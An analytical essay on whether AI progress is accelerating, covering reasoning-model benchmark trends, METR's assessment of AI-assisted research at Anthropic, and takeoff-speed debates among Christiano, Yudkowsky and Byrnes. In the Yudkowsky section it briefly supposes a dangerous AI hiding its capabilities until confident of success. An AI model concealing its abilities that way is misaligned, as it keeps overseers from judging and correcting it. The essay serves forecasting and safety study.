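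OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI warns that the category is not clearly defined. Within a few months, developers had begun using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more computing power on each answer, so it is hard to credit a gain to any one of these changes.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a nearly matched comparison. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary model, in December 2024, and released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, a month later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 18% more training compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1. Ordinary models had been gaining about 6.4 points a year, so the difference equals roughly a year of progress. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version, a similar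 pair, differed by a point at most. Neither comparison is fully matched, because a reasoning model also uses more computing power to answer.

### The step in September 2024

Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting ordinary models, using index data from 1 September 2026. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the ordinary line by 6. The two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day the first reasoning models came out.

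That gap is 0.7 years of progress at the older pace. But the line for ordinary models includes several released after o1-mini. AI Impacts' method uses only earlier records, which run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and it gives a larger jump:

| Trend used | Yearly gain | Predicted for September 2024 | Reasoning models | Years of prior progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through ordinary models to February 2025 | 6.4 | 132.6 | 137.3 (fitted line) | 0.7 |
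| Records before o1-mini | 3.0 | 130.7 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 2.0 |

The second estimate is fragile in the same way as the ImageNet one. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score is about 121 to 130, so the earlier pace could have been from 0 to 7 points a year.

The two rows differ because ordinary models also began improving faster. Their best score rose by about 11 points a year between June 2024 and February 2025, when GPT-4.5 beat o1-mini's score. Ordinary models were therefore only five and a half months behind the first reasoning model. Engineered image recognisers also improved after AlexNet, but they took much longer to approach its score.

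Most of the lead over the old trend came after the initial step. By June 2026 the record was 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while the extended trend line for ordinary models would have reached 143.7. That is a lead of almost three years, of which the initial step accounts for only 0.7. The extension is hard to check because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

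No model released by mid-August beat the June record, so the record was then 2 points below the line for reasoning models. Two months without a new record is not unusual, since more than three months passed between the records of December 2024 and March 2025.

### Eight curves tested on later results

A straight line on each side of a chosen date will often fit better than one line through everything. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results that they had not been fitted to. It used four measures:

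- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code

The researchers compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, one had separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, and one was a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards at different rates. The most extreme was a hyperbola:

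score = a + b / (t₀ − t)

This curve goes to infinity at the date t₀.

For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. They then repeated this, adding one result at a time, and gave most weight to errors over the following six months. They also dropped individual results to see whether the best-performing curve changed.

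Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress moved to a new steady pace or keeps accelerating.

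On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to see.

This is much stronger evidence than ImageNet's two earlier contests provide. As in the older cases, one weakness is that the researchers divided the models into two kinds after reasoning models had become famous for their scores.

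### Time horizons rose faster without a first step

METR's time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) got the same figure, 196 days, when it remeasured the trend in January 2026 with new tasks and software. Epoch AI lists METR's estimates for individual models up to late 2025:

| Model | Released | Kind | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Ordinary | 5 minutes |
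| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Ordinary | 19 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Reasoning | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | Ordinary | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Reasoning | 289 minutes |

The first reasoning model was not a jump on this measure. It added a quarter of a doubling in twelve weeks, less than the 0.4 predicted by the long-run trend, and a non-reasoning model passed it the next month. DeepSeek's two models show a similarly small effect. R1 reached 27 minutes and V3 reached 18, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress.

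Progress sped up with reasoning models. The time horizon doubled about every eight and a half months from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about every four months from o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is very uncertain, with an interval from under two hours to 20 hours.

### How soon can anyone tell that the pace has changed?

Epoch AI's curves drew on more than a year of results from reasoning models. Ho and colleagues tested how soon an acceleration could be detected with an index of this kind. They simulated benchmark scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubles, then used a program to fit a line with one bend, without specifying where the bend was. The program flagged an acceleration if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it.

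With moderate noise, the program detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly any quicker to detect than a doubling.

The program also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace did not change, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. Even if it caught every real doubling, someone who gave a doubling a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to only about 23% after an alarm.

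On real data, the program found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast, just too little to trigger an alarm. It dated the change to spring 2024, months before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. In a separate analysis of results up to December 2025, Epoch AI found almost the same date, April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for that date ended in August, also before o1-preview.

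One possible reason is that the second analysis required the two lines to meet, which ruled out a step. If the scores really stepped up in September, the fitted line would have to start climbing earlier to reach them. Or progress may already have been accelerating for some other reason, which the faster gains of ordinary models in late 2024 would support. The same scores can therefore look like a jump in September or a bend in April, depending on whether the researchers allow a step.

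### A second acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that progress has sped up again at one leading company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period includes the first year of reasoning models, so this speed-up would be in addition to theirs.

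Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests this last result may differ because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The public index gives a similar result. Its record rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then by 18.2 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.4 times as fast. The June record still stood in mid-August, and extending the second period to that date lowers the ratio to 1.1.

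The shape of the change is also in doubt. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, the first of a new family of models, and it scored well above the company's earlier ones. A single high score at the end of a short series can make the estimated acceleration depend heavily on where the new trend is assumed to begin. Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.86 times if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

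Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A pseudonymous commenter refitted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. Some of what METR measured as a change of slope may therefore be a one-time jump.

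According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

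If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

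speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour)

Labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The estimate depends heavily on assuming equal weights.

### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly than the indexes. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and requires it to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

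That run used a test set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the same model scored 70.3%. Almost 30 points therefore depended on the software around the model. A fair comparison would require testing the March models on set-ups adapted to them just as carefully.

Even the rise to 70% amounts to about eight doublings of the odds of success in eight months. But the benchmark had no earlier trend, so we cannot convert the rise into years of prior progress. Its designers had looked for tasks that people find easy and current models fail, which guaranteed a starting score near zero. The models may have been improving for years at skills that did not yet raise their scores, as in the example of the ten-step answers.

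Results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, show how much a first announcement can overstate a gain. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI tested the model after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, with a large amount of computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems. The released model's score was still about five times the previous record.

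### Checkable tasks, a new thing to scale, or measurement?

Epoch AI's April report found acceleration in three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both fields, and a program can check the answers, as this kind of reinforcement learning requires. The acceleration may therefore be real but limited mainly to these fields.

METR has begun to test work that is harder to check. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These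 results show that models are weaker at such work, but it would take scores from several generations of models to show that they are also improving at it more slowly.

A second explanation is that developers found something new to scale, reinforcement learning, which at first added little to total training compute. In its notes on training compute, Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much compute as the initial training on text. Judging by xAI's launch slide, the figure for Grok 4, released three months later, was 100%. If the initial training takes 1 unit of compute, going from 10% to 100% multiplies the reinforcement learning by ten but raises the total only from 1.1 to 2 units. The next tenfold increase would raise the total from 2 units to 11. If the faster pace depended on early increases that added so little to the total, it should fade once they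 run out.

The index's growth had not slowed by June 2026, almost a year after Grok 4. But total budgets were also growing, and AI may have started helping with research just as the cheap gains ended. Nobody outside the companies has the data to separate these effects.

The way progress is measured could also explain part of the change. Neither the ECI nor the time horizon adjusts for how much compute a model uses to answer, so a model that improves by thinking for longer gets full credit for the gain. Lewis's concern about the spacing of index scores also applies here. More frequent releases do not explain the speed-up, because Epoch AI reached the same main conclusions after correcting for them.

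## What do past changeovers imply about sudden gains in future AI?

Past changeovers suggest that a new kind of AI would put benchmark records a few years, not decades, ahead of their trend, and might then speed up progress for much longer. The changeovers are weaker evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because none of the old benchmarks measured anything so broad. They also can't show how fast AI will improve once it does much of the research itself.

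### A slightly worse version first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known case for steady progress. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the economy, so its successor would arrive in a world that AI had changed.

He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

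Human evolution looks like a counterexample to steady progress, because human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build power stations. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for engineering ability. He argues that traits under selection change smoothly and other traits can change very quickly, whereas AI developers work directly on making AI useful. The historical survey of technologies gives this some support, since jumps were much more common in features that were not a product's main purpose.

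AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews eleven arguments for a jump near human-level AI. It finds none strong enough to raise the chance above the low rate for technology in general, though it considers the question open. One argument is that developers could run a huge number of copies as soon as they had one AGI. AI Impacts answers that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore amplify an existing jump but not create one.

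Another argument for sudden gains is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so finding it would bring most of the benefit at once. AI Impacts points out that people have discovered many simple ideas, yet large jumps are still rare. This reply depends on comparing intelligence with other technologies, so someone who thinks intelligence is a special case will not be convinced.

### Continuity relative to inputs

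*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AGI. The plans rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI ability will not jump suddenly as long as computing power, data and research effort increase fairly gradually. If that is right, developers can test safety measures on today's models and prepare for somewhat more advanced abilities.

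The assumption sets no limit on progress per year. Suppose ability rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in inputs, which normally takes two years. If inputs instead grew a thousandfold in one year, ability would rise by three units, which would normally take six years. AI Impacts' method would count that as a five-year jump, but on a plot of ability against inputs on a logarithmic scale, every point would lie on the same straight line.

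Shah and colleagues' plans can also handle sudden gains that are rare, affect only a narrow skill, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

Their main evidence comes from language models tested on many tasks at once. In a 2024 study, Owen predicted combined benchmark scores for models with ten times as much training compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of its compute. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as compute increased 100,000-fold.

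A prediction error of 20 points still allows for large surprises, since AlexNet's error rate was only 7 points below the earlier trend. The studies also compare language models with one another, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a new method replaces the old one.

On individual tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which performance jumped from chance to above 90%. GPT-3 did so on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 on a task chosen because earlier models did badly on it. Both models probably used about ten times as much compute as the ones before them, so models trained with intermediate amounts of compute might have shown a gradual rise. Smoother scoring rules remove some of the other apparent jumps.

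The 2025 International AI Safety Report likewise considered sudden large gains unlikely but possible.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, went through Christiano's essay point by point in September 2021, and the two then debated it in an online chat. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if the change is sudden, researchers must have their safety methods ready without having tested them on anything similar.

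Yudkowsky mainly objects that an AI with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. He knows of no earlier company that had nearly all of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and no forerunner of Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions. He thinks AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to existing AI techniques, but it broke the trend in playing strength. He accepts that people can always find precursors afterwards, but says the precursors' results need not follow a smooth curve.

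He also argues that feedback can turn a tiny difference into an enormous one. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons release more neutrons. If each one produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, they multiply to about 22 billion. Similarly, an AI slightly better at improving AI might make progress self-sustaining when it would otherwise have died out.

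Christiano expects that feedback to build up visibly. He expects AI to double the speed of AI research at some point, then perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He thinks AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and he sees no reason for this to happen only once AI can double its abilities in seconds.

He attributes AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field where a single programmer could previously hold the record. Even then, he estimates the jump at only a few years of progress. Yudkowsky's other main example, AlphaFold 2, supports Yudkowsky's view better on some measurement scales than on others.

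The two also disagree about how much warning people would get from the economy. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep early AI from having much effect on world output, so growth could look normal until an AI was powerful enough to get around those obstacles. He also thinks a dangerous AI might hide what it could do until it was confident of success.

### A method that stays obscure until it works

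*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a more specific account of how a jump could happen. Byrnes doubts that large language models will ever lead to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field, and expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and its one basic design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

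Christiano's argument implies that weaker but useful versions of this method would come first. Byrnes thinks there may be almost none. In his view, language models became useful early because they learned to imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human-level understanding. Until it did, few people would notice the new method, because language models would be better at everything it could do. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more.

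He guesses that going from clear relevance to superintelligence would take zero to two years and at most 30 person-years of research. He also expects training to need very little computing power, perhaps a single gaming graphics card.

The historical cases support the idea that a new method can take over quickly. On the English-German test, neural translation took the lead within a year, though that put it only about two years ahead of the earlier trend. Neural networks had set records on handwriting and speech sounds before they won on ImageNet, so they were not completely obscure.

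AlexNet used far more training compute than the engineered systems it beat, and researchers only later found ways to match its performance with much less. A new method that performed far better and needed far less compute from the start would be unlike any of the learned methods that took over from 2011 to 2016.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objects that many of Christiano's arguments apply to any kind of AI, not just language models. Byrnes replies to arguments of this kind that progress will be steady only if some obstacle stays hard to overcome for years and keeps an already impressive system from becoming superintelligent. He can't think of a plausible one. The need for large experiments has been such an obstacle for language models, but he expects his brain-like systems to need only small ones.

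### Smooth ability, sudden effects

Even if ability rises smoothly, its effects can arrive suddenly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. The AI-driven part can grow quickly for years before it is large enough to affect the total much.

Suppose AI starts at 0.1% of the economy and the rest grows by 3% a year. The table shows how fast total output grows if the AI part triples or grows tenfold each year.

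| AI's yearly growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 16% | 37% | 78% | 129% |
| Tenfold | 4% | 12% | 80% | 432% | | | | |

The AI part follows a smooth curve in both rows. With threefold growth, output completes a four-year doubling about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, which barely counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. With tenfold growth, the one-year doubling comes first, so the takeoff isn't slow by that definition.

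*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous but rapid progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which is dangerous even though the slope has no sudden steps. It discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

Thresholds can also make a small improvement much more valuable. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with a hypothetical gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun would also be much more expensive and value for money would not jump.

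But the speed of the bullets would still jump, and a benchmark score is more like bullet speed than value for money. AI Impacts' reply is therefore a reason to think sudden economic gains are less likely, but it doesn't rule out jumps in ability. The reply also depends on manufacturers knowing about the threshold in advance.

Google Translate crossed a modest threshold of this kind when neural translation became good enough for public use. Its users then received the gains from gradual research all at once.

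### Are image, speech and translation tests a fair comparison?

The three changeovers are a small and unrepresentative sample. They are famous because neural networks outperformed engineered methods, and all three depended on related techniques, so they are not independent tests of how new methods arrive. Each benchmark also measured one narrow task.

Shah and colleagues argue that jumps in broad ability should be rarer than jumps on narrow tasks. If a job needs several skills, a sudden gain in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If one skill can substitute for another, overall progress is the sum of many separate advances, and smaller-than-expected gains in some partly offset larger-than-expected gains in others.

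Neural networks reached speech, images, translation, protein folding and weather forecasting in different years, so an average of all five records would have shown a series of smaller steps, even though much the same family of methods produced the gains.

That protection is weaker now because a single language model can write code, solve maths problems and translate, so one new training method can improve many skills at once. The shift to reasoning models is the best available test, because Epoch AI measured it on a broad index. The first step of that shift produced a gain equal to at most about two years of earlier progress. But this is only one case, and some of the tasks in the index depend on the same skills.

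### Does heavier investment make jumps rarer?

Christiano predicts that jumps become rarer as spending rises, because well-funded competitors have already made the easy improvements. Speech recognition partly supports him. A large research programme had improved the engineered record so much by 2004 that Microsoft's first deep network did not beat it in 2011. By contrast, the ImageNet competition was two years old and had six teams when AlexNet won by a wide margin.

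Weather forecasting shows that heavy spending on one method does not prevent a newcomer from doing much better with another. Governments had paid for physics-based forecasts for decades, but learned models still improved on the best of them by about five years' worth of progress. In the 2021 debate, Christiano acknowledged that a faster-improving competitor could produce a large gain, but he expected that it would usually enter the field while it was still slightly worse than the leader.

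Sudden increases in spending can also cause jumps. Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending on AI research went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year. The stability of spending therefore matters for forecasting, as well as its level.

### The exception for a new method

DeepMind's assumption does not cover every change of method. Shah and colleagues say that a big enough shift could change the rate of progress, and that they would then have to rethink their approach to safety. They are less worried about new training techniques within the current approach to AI, which they think could also produce a jump, but probably won't.

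The move from hand-designed features to neural networks was arguably the kind of shift they exclude, so the old changeovers provide evidence about a case that their language-model evidence doesn't cover. These changeovers suggest that even a fundamental change of method usually brings an initial gain worth only a few years of progress. On ImageNet, the faster pace that followed mattered more than the initial gain. A safety plan that could handle the initial gain might therefore still be too slow for the progress that follows.

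Reasoning models show that a gain can look modest relative to time but large relative to inputs such as training compute. DeepSeek's R1 used about 18% more training compute than V3, and its score was higher by about a year's worth of progress. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year. At that rate, an 18% increase takes about six weeks. The comparison isn't exact, because a normal year's progress also includes better algorithms, and R1 uses more compute to answer. Google's similar pair of models hardly differed in score.

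### When AI does the research

People did the research in all the historical changeovers, so the cases can't show what happens when AI does it. Shah and colleagues discuss a simple growth model, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate depends on A^(λ − β). Growth keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β, because each improvement speeds up the next, but progress slows if λ is smaller.

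The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the last when r is 1.2, and about 15% more when r is 0.83. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. The data therefore do not settle whether automated research would accelerate indefinitely.

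The model also leaves out important factors. Researchers need ideas, but they also need computing power to run experiments, and ignoring this makes the model's estimate of growth too high. The number of chips would probably increase, and leaving that out biases the estimate downward.

A surge caused by automated research would not contradict DeepMind's assumption, because research effort is one of its inputs. This makes the assumption hard to test, since people could attribute almost any sudden gain to increased research effort unless someone had measured that effort separately.

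METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there, perhaps doubling the pace of progress. That fits Christiano's expectation of a gradual build-up, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump, because the reactor in Yudkowsky's analogy would also have looked ordinary just before it passed its threshold.

### What would change their minds?

Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement they could test. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano wrote that if he lost the bet, he might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%.

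In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI said its model used general-purpose techniques and was not built for the contest, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Christiano confirmed the result, according to a later comment on the bet.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is weak evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* notes that a Google model had already solved a medium-hard US olympiad problem in May. Christiano had also warned that the bet revealed little about fields where many people work, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was hardly any past trend to extrapolate. Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally could now give Yudkowsky up to twice as much weight. Christiano thought a smaller change would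 be reasonable, since neither had studied the question carefully.

AI Impacts would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure people had already worked hard to improve. AlphaFold 2 comes closest among the cases here, since teams had competed to predict protein structures since 1994, but it passes the ten-year threshold on only one of three scales.

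Shah and colleagues would be worried by a model that suddenly went from failing at many skills to performing them reliably, without a large increase in inputs. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 was large and rapid, but it happened on one benchmark and took eight months.

Yudkowsky said that world economic growth of 10% in a year, clearly caused by widespread AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. He also thought the economy was much more likely to double over four years if Christiano was right. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted dramatic events at the end but almost nothing distinctive beforehand, which made it hard to test in time.

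Byrnes's view is easier to test because he says language models will never reach superintelligence. He also doubts that they could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help, so if they did, it would be strong evidence against his view. He expects them to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software, but METR's findings at Anthropic already put that in doubt. Steady progress in language models would not by itself refute his forecast of a jump, though, because he expects the new method to get little attention until shortly before it overtakes them.
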